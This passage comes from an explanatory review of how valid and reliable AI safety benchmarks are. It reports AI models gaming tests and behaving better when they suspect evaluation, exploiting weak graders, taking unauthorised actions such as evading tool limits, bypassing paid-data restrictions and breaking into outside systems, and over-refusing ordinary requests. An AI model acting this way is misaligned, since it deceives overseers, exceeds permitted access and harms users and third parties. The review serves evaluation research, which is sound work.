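The suite may also miss some side effects. Jagadeesh and colleagues checked ordinary conversations separately and found that refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. The increase is small in absolute terms, but it means almost twice as many users with everyday requests would be refused. Improvement on 44 evaluations makes improvement on an untested behaviour more likely, but three of the 53 tested behaviours got significantly worse, and it is impossible to tell from the scores whether an untested behaviour resembles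 the 44 or the three.

### Emergent misalignment

Bad behaviour can spread in the same way. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (briefly trained further) a model that had already had safety training, using computer code with security flaws. The model then sometimes gave harmful answers to unrelated remarks such as "I am bored". They called this emergent misalignment. Other researchers have since produced it by training models on bad advice about money, medicine and car maintenance.

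The effect is broad but varies between questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned several open models on narrow datasets and tested them on three sets of questions: 24 from the original research, 320 about harmful topics and 1,414 that ordinary users might ask. They generated 50 or 100 answers to each question. Average harmlessness scores could range from 73 for one question to 99 for another. The original 24 questions, in their usual format, almost always produced the worst results, so a researcher who used only those would overestimate how broad the effect is.

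This unevenness is not entirely due to chance. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues could predict between 20% and 50% of the variation in harmlessness after the harmful fine-tuning, using only a model's internal response to each question beforehand. The questions therefore differ in how much they reveal about the same change in the model.

Researchers disagree about the cause. One theory is that models learn from human writing to imitate many kinds of character, and that training on harmful answers makes a malicious character more prominent. Such a character would be close to a real common trait. Another theory is that any further training can partly overwrite a model's safety training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found some support for the second theory when they fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public website. The lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment, but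 even the highest-rated ones caused some.

The second theory is that safety scores fall together because they all depend on the same stage of training. This could happen even if honesty and resistance to misuse were separate properties.

How closely the scores move together also depends on earlier training. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned two models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. One had received the beneficial-trait training, and the other had received no reinforcement learning. The table shows how far each score fell:

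| Evaluation | Without reinforcement learning | With beneficial-trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

In the first model, all five scores fell by similar amounts, so an evaluator could have inferred the general damage from the health scores alone. In the second, the general misalignment score fell only a quarter as much as the HealthBench score. How well one benchmark represents others may therefore vary between models. The comparison cannot establish whether the beneficial-trait training caused the difference, because standard reinforcement learning might have had the same effect.

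### Agent-safety scores and three outside measures

Even if a real trait connects the evaluations, it matters only if it also affects behaviour outside them. Wang and colleagues, whose study has already supplied evidence about capability, tested up to 22 models on benchmarks for AI agents and on three further measures. One was success on 40 retail tasks with a simulated customer. Another was how often a model avoided blackmail or leaks in 100 decisions from fictional scenarios. The third was how safely it answered 50 forbidden requests inside three published jailbreaks. The table gives the rank correlations after the researchers controlled for knowledge:

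| Safety score | Success on retail tasks | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge, specificity | −0.09 | 0.37 | −0.11 |
| R-Judge, balanced accuracy | 0.19 | 0.04 | −0.20 |
| InjecAgent | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

Only the correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance is statistically significant. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so this correlation is not evidence that AgentHarm measures safety in general. Two models had no usable AgentHarm score. If both had scored as very safe, the correlation would be 0.46 and its confidence interval would include zero.

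None of the safety scores had a detectable association with success on the retail tasks beyond what knowledge explained. A near-zero correlation with customer service would be a sign of discriminant validity rather than a failure of the benchmarks, but the study is too small to establish one. With 18 models, it had only about a 35% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4, and an 80% chance of detecting one of about 0.62. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4 would require about 47 independent models.

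Small samples can also produce strong correlations by chance, such as the −0.64 between AgentHarm and R-Judge, which disappeared in a sample of 18 models. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of them had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

Noise within the benchmarks is unlikely to explain the weak results. Internal consistency was at least 0.96 for R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, measured by splitting each benchmark at random into two halves, correlating the halves across models, and adjusting the result to the full length. The median correlation between different benchmarks was 0.22, and Spearman's correction for noise would raise it only to about 0.23.

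R-Judge shows how little a high internal consistency can guarantee. Its main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Of the test's 571 records, 301 are unsafe. A program that labelled every record unsafe would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 301/571, or 0.527, so its F1 would be 0.690. Five of the 21 models scored below this, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records but scored only 0.702. Yet the internal consistency of F1 across the 21 models was 0.96. A model that tends to answer "unsafe" does so in both halves of the test, which makes the scores on the two halves agree.

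### Models that recognise a test

A model can similarly behave better whenever it detects signs of a test. Its answers to all the items then shift together, and the shift becomes part of the true score, as any stable error does.

If every model improved by the same amount, the ranking and alpha would stay the same, but all the models would look safer than they are. A difference between models does more damage. Suppose that a benchmark has 100 items, and that behaviour in ordinary use contributes one unit of variance to each item and chance contributes seven. Now suppose that models also differ in how much they improve when they suspect a test, that this is unrelated to their ordinary behaviour, and that it adds two more units to every item:

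| Response to a suspected test | Alpha | Correlation with ordinary behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The same for every model | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Different between models | 0.98 | 0.57 |

The second benchmark is much worse, although it looks better by the usual standard. Adding items, repeating the test or using a different judge would not help. Adding a benchmark from another team would not help either if the models also recognise it as a test.

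An evaluator can measure how a model's behaviour shifts under testing by giving it the same task with and without a sign that it is a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with two Anthropic models and a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark lowered the cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The gap between the models was therefore 23 percentage points without the line and 46 with it.

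On a larger set of tempting tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 cheated on an ordinary programming task whose grader had accidental flaws, and peralice judged that it exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did. The work took a few days, and the before-and-after comparison used only one task, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

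*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic analysed transcripts from its automated audits with tools that read the model's internal state. In 43% of transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2, the tools linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without knowing the size and direction of the change, nobody can correct the scores for it.

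A model that suspects it is being tested may behave worse rather than better. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, was testing the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5 when the model attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. But it often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in models from other developers. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

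Good behaviour is just as hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models did better than Mythos 5. The cause could be better training or a better ability to recognise tests, and either would raise a benchmark score.

Test awareness could account for part of OpenAI's training result, since the model might have learned to recognise evaluations from the extra conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues addressed this with 16 evaluations based on data from real use. The trained model did better on 14 of them, so recognising artificial prompts is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the average gain on these 16 was 3.6 points, so the average for the other 37 must have been about 11.5 points. The models may have had less room to improve on real conversations, or the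 artificial evaluations may exaggerate the benefit.

### Evidence from real systems

Recent incidents show that models can still take harmful or unauthorised actions on real systems. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will behave as intended, and that several properties that let people oversee these agents are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. This affects benchmarks as well as daily use, because evaluators often rely on a model's written reasoning to find out why it behaved well or badly.

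Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude models. The models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic says the effects were minimal. None of the four is a failure to refuse a harmful request, so even a perfectly valid refusal benchmark might not have predicted them.

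More serious incidents may be too rare for an ordinary benchmark to detect. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the first three cases in a search of about 141,000 transcripts, or roughly one case per 47,000. At that rate, a benchmark with 5,000 independent items would have about a 10% chance of producing at least one such case. A later search of about 481 million transcripts of many kinds found the same four cases and no others as severe.

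These reports can't show whether models with better benchmark scores cause fewer incidents. They mostly cover one developer's models during tests and internal work, where normal safeguards may be off. Wang and colleagues likewise say that none of their three outside measures estimates harm in real use.

A direct test would compare the suite scores of many released models with their later incidents per million uses. The searches for incidents would have to be equally thorough, because a developer that examines hundreds of millions of transcripts will find more incidents than one that waits for complaints. Researchers would also need to compare models in similar jobs, since an agent with access to email and company servers has more opportunities to cause harm than a chatbot that only answers questions.

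## Reviews of which risks the benchmarks cover

Refusal benchmarks don't test most of the unintended actions that Anthropic reported on real systems. Analyzing refusal scores could not have revealed this gap, because a correlation requires two sets of scores and there are no scores for an untested risk. Finding out what a benchmark leaves out requires reading its items and comparing them with a list of what it should contain.

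In psychology, *content validity* is how well a test's items represent all the important parts of its construct. Reviewers usually assess it by first choosing a taxonomy, which is a list of categories the construct should include. People or a language model then assign each item, or each whole benchmark, to one or more categories, and the reviewers count the entries in each. No AI model has to take the test, so the result doesn't depend on which models are available.

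Many benchmarks have no agreed definition of their subject to check the items against. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 78.2% define what they measure, but 47.8% of those definitions are contested. Only about 41% of all the benchmarks therefore have a widely accepted definition. Coverage matters most when a subject has several parts, and 61.2% of the benchmarks treat their subject that way.

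Builders also need to choose items that represent the definition. Of the 445 benchmarks, 55.2% use at least some targeted sampling, in which builders define a range of tasks and deliberately pick items from it. Only 17.1% draw any items at random from a defined range. Neither method helps if the range omits something important. Because 42.6% of the benchmarks reuse data from earlier ones, they can also have the same gaps. These figures describe language-model benchmarks in general, and only about 36 of them concern alignment.

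### Fixed tests for known risks

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and sorted them by how much the builders already knew about the risk:

| What the benchmark looks for | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Known risks, with predefined tests | A fixed list of jailbreak prompts | 170 |
| New ways to trigger known risks | Software that keeps varying an attack | 33 |
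| Known machine-learning problems that safety tests usually ignore | Failures on data unlike the training data | 5 |
| Risks that nobody specified in advance | Herd behaviour among interacting models | 2 |

Most benchmarks test predefined risks, as one would expect from a fixed set of items. Red teams (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) or investigators who study real incidents usually do the open-ended searches for new failures. The 170 benchmarks in the first row may cover very different risks, so the table can't show whether privacy or self-harm is missing.

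More worryingly, only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%) come with an explicit statement of which risks they leave out. Anyone using the other 138 has to work out the gaps from the test items.

A benchmark may include a serious risk but give it little weight in the score. On a plain pass/fail test, helping a user write an insult can lower a model's score as much as helping them build a weapon. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of the benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard.

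### Categories with many benchmarks and little variety

Li and colleagues, who found no agreement between four agent benchmarks, also catalogued 40 benchmarks of agents' behaviour published between April 2023 and March 2026. They sorted these into ten categories of risk and recorded whether each risk was a main aim of the benchmark, a side issue or absent. Prompt injection and tool misuse were each a main aim of five benchmarks, and harmful requests and misaligned goals of four each. The table shows the other six categories:

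| Risk | Benchmarks with this as a main aim | Limits of the coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction between agents | 9 | All use isolated test environments and a restricted set of tools |
| Memory | 7 | None tests whether agents forget safety instructions when they condense their history |
| Autonomy and loss of control | 6 | All use isolated test environments |
| Privacy | 6 | All test privacy together with other risks |
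| Effects on the surroundings | 3 | Nearly all the hazards involve household robots |
| Robustness | 0 | Seven benchmarks touch on it as a side issue |

Li and colleagues conclude that the number of benchmarks in a category often overstates how thoroughly they test it. For example, the benchmarks dedicated to memory test deliberate attacks, such as planting false information, but an agent can also lose information without being attacked. If a user tells an agent to ask before deleting any files, the agent may drop that instruction when its history becomes too long and it writes a summary. Li and colleagues say that real incidents have happened this way.

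The benchmarks have a similar gap in how they measure success. Of the 40, 24 measure only unsafe behaviour, so an agent that refused every task could get a perfect score on those 24.

Turning the counts into ratings also requires judgement. In their summary, Li and colleagues rate coverage of tool misuse as "high" and prompt injection as "moderate", though each is a main aim of five benchmarks. The first author made the initial assignments alone. Three language models then reviewed the 450 decisions, including those about five related datasets and tools. For 99.1% of the decisions, no model suggested a change. Li and colleagues warn that this probably overstates reliability, because the models saw the existing answers before giving their own.

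### Benchmark questions and the EU's list of risks

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) classified 194,955 individual questions from six benchmarks. They took their taxonomy from the EU's Code of Practice, which turns the EU AI Act into commitments for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The taxonomy lists 13 capabilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, and nine propensities (ways a model tends to behave), such as discriminating.

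Experts first labelled a sample of 597 questions. Prandi and colleagues compared three language models with the experts and used the best one, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the full set. The last column below shows each category's share of questions, averaged over the six benchmarks. The shares add up to more than 100% because a question can belong to several categories.

| Category | Questions | Average share |
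|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state false information as fact) | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Tendency to use capabilities harmfully | 1,857 | 12.4% |
| Processing text, images and other media | 9,502 | 7.9% |
| Long-term planning | 851 | 3.0% |
| Eleven other categories | 5 to 1,353 each | Under 1% each |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
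| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
| Automated AI research | 0 | 0% |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems | 0 | 0% |

The choice of benchmarks explains much of this result. Four of the six, including MMLU, are general tests of knowledge or reasoning, which would not be expected to cover risks such as self-replication. Only TruthfulQA and the bias benchmark BBQ target a safety problem directly. The catalogue by Li and colleagues includes public benchmarks from 2025 for self-replication (RepliBench), hidden sabotage under monitoring (SHADE-Arena) and collusion (ColludeBench). The empty categories are therefore gaps in a set of well-known tests, not in all public benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to examine the evidence developers commonly present in public.

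Some of the larger categories test their risks less well than their question counts suggest. MMLU supplies most of the hallucination questions, because any wrong answer to a factual question counts as a hallucination. Most of the questions about other media are pure text, such as a geometry problem that describes a diagram. The 813 questions on misalignment mostly test knowledge of ethical theories. BBQ supplies 96.4% of the bias questions, and its accuracy scores rank models more as a reasoning test would than as other bias tests do.

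The figure of 12.4% for harmful use of capabilities comes almost entirely from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert-written questions. Gemini assigned 1,852 of the exam's 2,500 questions to this category and the same number to hallucination. It may have routinely attached both labels to the same questions.

At the other extreme, autonomy has only five questions. A model that passed all five could still fail up to 45% of similar questions, at the 95% confidence level. The six benchmarks cover 17 of the 22 categories (77%) if one question is enough for a category to count, but only 12 (55%) if a category needs at least 100.

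Combining categories can hide gaps too. Prandi and colleagues grouped the categories under four broad risks and calculated that 88.2% of questions were relevant to harmful manipulation. That figure includes every question on hallucination and bias. Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the full set, concern a model's ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive.

### High alpha with empty categories

An empty category changes neither the number of items nor their average correlation, so alpha can't reveal it. Suppose the 194,955 questions had an average correlation of only 0.001 across models. Then

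alpha = 194,955 × 0.001 / (1 + 194,954 × 0.001) = 0.995

Five of the 22 categories would still be empty. If someone added 50 questions about evading human oversight, and these correlated with nothing else, alpha would remain 0.995. An evaluator who looked only at alpha would not notice the empty categories or the added coverage.

Weighting every category equally does not solve the problem. If the evaluator calculated one score for each of the 17 non-empty categories, and these scores had an average correlation of 0.5, their alpha would be 0.94. The five empty categories would not affect the calculation.

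Petrova and Burden's study of 37 behaviours shows how easily a benchmark suite could omit a risk without anyone noticing. Scores for attitudes to shutdown were almost uncorrelated with the other scores. If the researchers had left them out, alpha would have risen slightly from 0.978, and no one could have detected the omission from the remaining 36 scores.

### Disagreements about lists and labels

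Whether a category is empty depends on which list is used. Robustness has no dedicated benchmark in the catalogue by Li and colleagues, while the closest category in the EU list, unreliable performance, has more than 36,000 questions. The two reviews cover different benchmarks and apply different standards. Li and colleagues count only benchmarks designed to test robustness, for example by checking whether an agent behaves the same way when a request is reworded. Prandi and colleagues include questions that test reliability only indirectly, but they too found no systematic tests of repeated or slightly altered questions.

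The lists also differ in scope. Li and colleagues treat privacy as a separate category, but the EU list does not. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) use seven categories that include carbon emissions and the working conditions of people who label data. They note that no taxonomy of social impacts is widely accepted. A benchmark builder could therefore report complete coverage by choosing a list that matches what the benchmark already tests.

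Coders disagree about how to classify items even when they work from a fixed list. Bean and colleagues had two people review 46 of the articles in their study. Agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a question with four possible answers, that would mean the two reviewers gave the same answer about 64% of the time.

Using language models to classify benchmarks doesn't remove the disagreement. Wang and colleagues asked seven models to sort four agent-safety benchmarks and two outside measures into three constructs. The models' agreement was 0.61 on a similar scale, even though they had only three options. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) describes earlier research on content analysis, which found fair agreement between models and people in some studies and very poor agreement in others.

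Gemini did better than this in the EU study. Its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. But this agreement provides almost no evidence of how well Gemini recognises questions in rare categories. Gemini found only 17 questions on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats in the full set. If that count is right, the experts' sample of 597 questions had about a 5% chance of including any of them. The zeros are still plausible, given what the six benchmarks contain.

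### What developers report when they release a model

A public benchmark can fill a gap only if someone runs it and publishes the result. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists which results developers reported for seven leading models released in 2025, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. It covers nine benchmarks of general capability and nine of safety and responsible AI. Developers reported 36 of the 63 possible capability results but only five of the 63 possible safety results.

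Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results for more than two of the nine safety benchmarks. These include BBQ, HarmBench and WMDP, but none specifically tests self-replication, automated AI research or collusion, so even a complete table would leave several of the EU categories empty. The low number of results also reflects the choice of benchmarks, since developers may have published results on others. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies in *EvalSafetyGap* and found no single broad safety protocol that developers of leading models consistently use.

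Reuel and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. They scored each one from 0 to 3 for how much detail it gave on each social impact. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, and those that companies published at release averaged 0.56. Outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of the gap probably arose because the researchers searched for outside studies of each impact, so nearly all of those studies gave some detail on it, while a developer's report scored zero for every impact it left out.

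Interviews with developers suggest why some areas remain uncovered. One developer said companies often run these evaluations only if they help sell a product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. The same person said of bias, "it's something we downplay". Reuel and colleagues found reporting on bias had declined over time, though the average rose from 0.32 to 1.09 between the second and third quarters of 2025.

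Coverage gaps also include some of the most serious harms. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) examines public documentation for 14 image and video generators. Among those with a model or system card (a document describing a model and its tests), only OpenAI's Sora models had sections on child safety and child sexual abuse material. The paper stresses that missing documentation does not prove that safeguards are missing.

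A document can mention a risk that nobody has tested. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds that the safety sections of model cards often warn that a model may produce harmful content without explaining how anyone tested the model or what failures they saw.

Developers' private tests probably fill some of the gaps. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers added sections on manipulation, misalignment and autonomous replication to their safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks describe how a company plans to evaluate and control its models, so a new section doesn't show that the tests have been run. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with solid evaluations of scheming and automated AI research, which is one of the five categories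 with no questions in the EU study.

Stanford HAI likewise notes that leading developers test their models internally but rarely disclose benchmark results that outsiders can compare. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a private test of automated research covers the subject well or consists of a few narrow tasks, unless the developer also publishes the test items or lets an independent reviewer read them.

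## Reliability calculations that count coverage

A content review can show which areas a suite leaves out, but not how much the omissions matter. If models ranked the same way in every area, a narrow suite would give almost the same ranking as a broad one. Evaluators can use generalizability theory to estimate how much a ranking would change if they had chosen other content areas, formats or judges. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out the theory in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), and Robert Brennan developed it further in *Generalizability Theory* (2001).

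Classical test theory combines all sources of error into one term. Generalizability theory separates them, as *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains in a study of human and AI essay raters. An evaluator can then work out which source to sample more widely.

### Items within areas

Suppose a suite has *a* content areas with *n* items in each, and a model's score is its average over all of them. Differences between models then have three sources. Vm is the variance between models that holds across areas. Vma is the model-by-area part, which arises because a model may be unusually good or bad in one area. Vmi is the variance specific to single items, including chance. The share of the variance in scores that would carry over to a new sample of areas is

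G = Vm / (Vm + Vma/a + Vmi/(a n))

Adding items to the existing areas shrinks only the last term, while adding areas shrinks the last two.

As an invented example, let Vm = 1, Vma = 1 and Vmi = 4. For 200 fraud prompts, G is 1 / (1 + 1 + 4/200), or 0.50. An evaluator who had only those prompts would calculate a reliability of 2 / 2.02, or 0.99, because all 200 share the fraud-specific variance and the evaluator can't separate it from the general variance. With 200 prompts split evenly across twenty areas, G would be 1 / (1 + 1/20 + 4/200), or 0.93.

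| Areas | Items per area | Alpha | Stratified alpha | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 40 | 0.980 | 0.984 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.977 | 0.981 | 0.93 |

Alpha falls slightly as coverage improves, so a builder who chose between these designs by alpha would pick the fraud test.

Stratified alpha is a version for tests with known parts. The evaluator calculates alpha within each area, uses it to estimate the error in that area's score, and adds up the errors:

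stratified alpha = 1 − sum of [area variance × (1 − area alpha)] / variance of the total

It counts stable differences between areas as real, whereas ordinary alpha treats some of them as noise. This makes it the better estimate for someone who cares only about the areas already in the suite, but it gives no information about other areas.

Omega hierarchical comes from a factor analysis with one general factor and a further factor for each area. It is the share of the total score's variance that comes from the general factor alone:

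omega hierarchical = (sum of the items' loadings on the general factor)² / variance of the total

Alpha also counts variance from the area factors as reliable. In this example, omega hierarchical has the same true value as G because every item is equally related to the general factor. But an analyst who had only the fraud prompts would mistake the fraud factor for the general one and report 0.99. No coefficient calculated from fraud prompts alone can show how models behave in other areas.

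A simple alternative is to calculate alpha from the area scores instead of the items. For twenty areas of ten items, this gives 0.93, the same as G. By this reasoning, the alpha of 0.80 for the 33 evaluations of OpenAI's models is more informative than the same alpha would be for 33 similar prompts. It suggests that the average would correlate at about 0.80 with the average of 33 other evaluations of the same kinds.

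### How large the model-by-area part is

For refusal, the model-by-area part may be small. After accounting for each model's general readiness to refuse, Zhang and colleagues found that results on prompts from the same harm category correlated at only 0.027 on average, compared with 0.004 for prompts from different categories. In the worked example, prompts in the same area share 20% of their non-general variance. If they shared 2.7%, the 200 fraud prompts would generalize to other harms at about 0.86 instead of 0.50. The conversion is rough because correlations between pass/fail results understate the underlying ones. The model configurations agreed only moderately about which categories were hardest, with a Kendall's W of 0.465.

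Results differ for a suite that combines several safety properties. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested models on four benchmarks covering bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusal and sycophancy. Each model answered directly and through three harnesses. Changes in model rankings between benchmarks made up 58.8% of the random variance, and G for the combined score was only 0.25.

Gringras projects that 12 benchmarks and eight harnesses would raise G to 0.51. If nearly all the error came from benchmarks, tripling their number would by itself raise G to about 0.50, so the extra harnesses seem to add little. Reaching 0.80 would take about 48 benchmarks under the same assumption. The estimate of G is very uncertain. The main analysis covered only five models, the 95% interval for G runs from 0 to 0.88, and removing the sycophancy benchmark raised G to 0.58. Gringras concludes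 that the data don't support basing release decisions on one combined score, which is a safer conclusion than any particular value of G.

Larger datasets exist for tests of ability. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 54 models on nine benchmarks for AI agents, using a formula that nests tasks within benchmarks in the same way. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability of the ranking from 0.44 to 0.75. Running the full set cost more than $47,000, but running about 14 tasks per benchmark would cost $8,144 and still give a projected reliability of 0.71. These costs exclude building the benchmarks, which may be the main expense in a neglected area of safety.

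### Judges, formats and harnesses

The formula extends to anything else the evaluator could have chosen differently. If some judges favour certain models, the evaluator divides the variance this causes by the number of judges and adds the result to the denominator. The same method works for formats and harnesses.

Suppose that favouritism adds 0.5 to the example with twenty areas. With one judge, G falls from 0.93 to 0.64. But an evaluator with scores from only that judge would calculate 0.96, because the judge's preferences look like real differences between models. Averaging five judges would raise the true G to 0.85.

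Running the same judge twice doesn't solve this. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports a pilot with 20 responses in which a judge gave identical scores both times, producing a coefficient of 1.000. A bad judge that repeated its scores would get the same coefficient. Varying the wording of the scoring instructions is more informative because it can reveal instability even in a judge that always repeats its answers when the wording stays the same.

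Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated the sources of error in an average safety score. The data were 141 responses from four models to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark:

| Source of error | Share of error variance |
|---|---|
| Overall differences between the three judges | 43.8% |
| Differences between items in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
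| Judges disagreeing about particular items | 16.7% |
| Judges reacting differently to the scoring prompt's wording | 12.4% |

These shares describe the accuracy of an average score. A judge who is equally strict with every model shifts all the scores without changing the ranking. This shift matters to a regulator with a pass mark but not to a buyer choosing between models. Messing's analysis doesn't include judges' preferences for particular models, which could change the ranking.

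Judges affect other kinds of score too. The variance estimates in *CyclicJudge* (2026) for five models on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, imply that differences between judges made up 18% to 29% of the variance in single scores. Generating a new answer accounted for at most 9%, so adding a second judge would usually improve reliability more than adding a second run. The judge's relative influence also depends on what is being scored. In *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), the model under test explained more of the variation in scores for "concerning" behaviour than the judge did, but the judge explained at least as much as the model for "admirable" behaviour.

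Question format had an even larger effect in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026), which used five formats to ask models about 15 outcomes, including shutdown and loss of human oversight. The format changed 87.6% of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's. Simulated data with no format effect gave an average of 27.8%, so estimation error explains some of this but not most of it. G was 0.35. Doubling the number of repetitions would raise it to only 0.38, while doubling the number of formats would raise it to 0.52, and reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats. Safety benchmarks may need far fewer formats, because stated preferences may be less stable than refusals and the analysis kept only five models.

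The right calculation depends on what the evaluator wants to compare. Hardy and colleagues found reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking complete systems, each a model plus its harness, but 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the models alone on the same benchmarks. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test with 300 tasks and two harnesses, the reliability for ranking models was 0.148, and adding infinitely many similar tasks would raise it only to 0.153. A company buying a finished product can rely on the system figures, but a developer choosing a model to build on needs the model figures.

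A high G applies only to the conditions that the evaluator varied. *FlavourBench* (2026) reports a coefficient of 0.936 for 534 cooking tasks. The ranking should therefore hold for other cooking tasks, but the coefficient gives no reason to expect the same ranking in chemistry. A safety suite whose areas all concern refusal has the same limitation.

### Planning the content

The formula assumes that the areas in a suite are a fair sample of those it is supposed to represent. The builder can come closer to meeting this assumption by writing a content plan before writing any items. Bean and colleagues recommend defining the construct precisely, stating which aspects the benchmark leaves out, and choosing items by random or stratified sampling, in which each area has its own quota. Yu and colleagues want a limitations section that lists the risks a benchmark covers and excludes, along with its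 assumptions about how people will use the model. For example, the builder of a jailbreak benchmark should disclose if it leaves out manipulation over several turns.

Li and colleagues classify agent benchmarks by six features of method, including how realistic the environment is, where the pressure to misbehave comes from, and whether the score also counts usefulness. A plan could set quotas for these features as well as for topics, to avoid using the same kind of artificial test for every risk category.

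A plan takes little effort to write, but people may struggle to agree on it. Bean and colleagues suggest publishing their checklist as an appendix with a reason for every skipped item, which would at least show where people disagree. They also argue that a small, well-sampled dataset can be more valid than a large one, so planning may reduce computing costs later.

The plan should also include items of varied difficulty within each area. Builders can estimate difficulty with item response models like those of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues. If all the hard items concern fraud and all the easy ones concern privacy, the privacy items will hardly affect how the strongest models rank. Estimating difficulty requires answers from many models, and the estimates will go out of date as models improve. Easy items on serious hazards can stay in a separate set that every model must pass.

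### Reporting scores by area

Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each part of a construct separately, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend separate scores when benchmarks turn out to measure different abilities. Li and colleagues compared four agent benchmarks and kept the scores separate rather than merging them into one leaderboard.

An area's score is less precise when it rests on few prompts. If a model passes eight of ten prompts in an area, the 95% margin of error is about 25 percentage points. With 100 prompts at the same pass rate, it is about eight points, but testing twenty areas that way would take 2,000 prompts. Running that many is affordable for most chat models but could be expensive for agents that take many steps per task.

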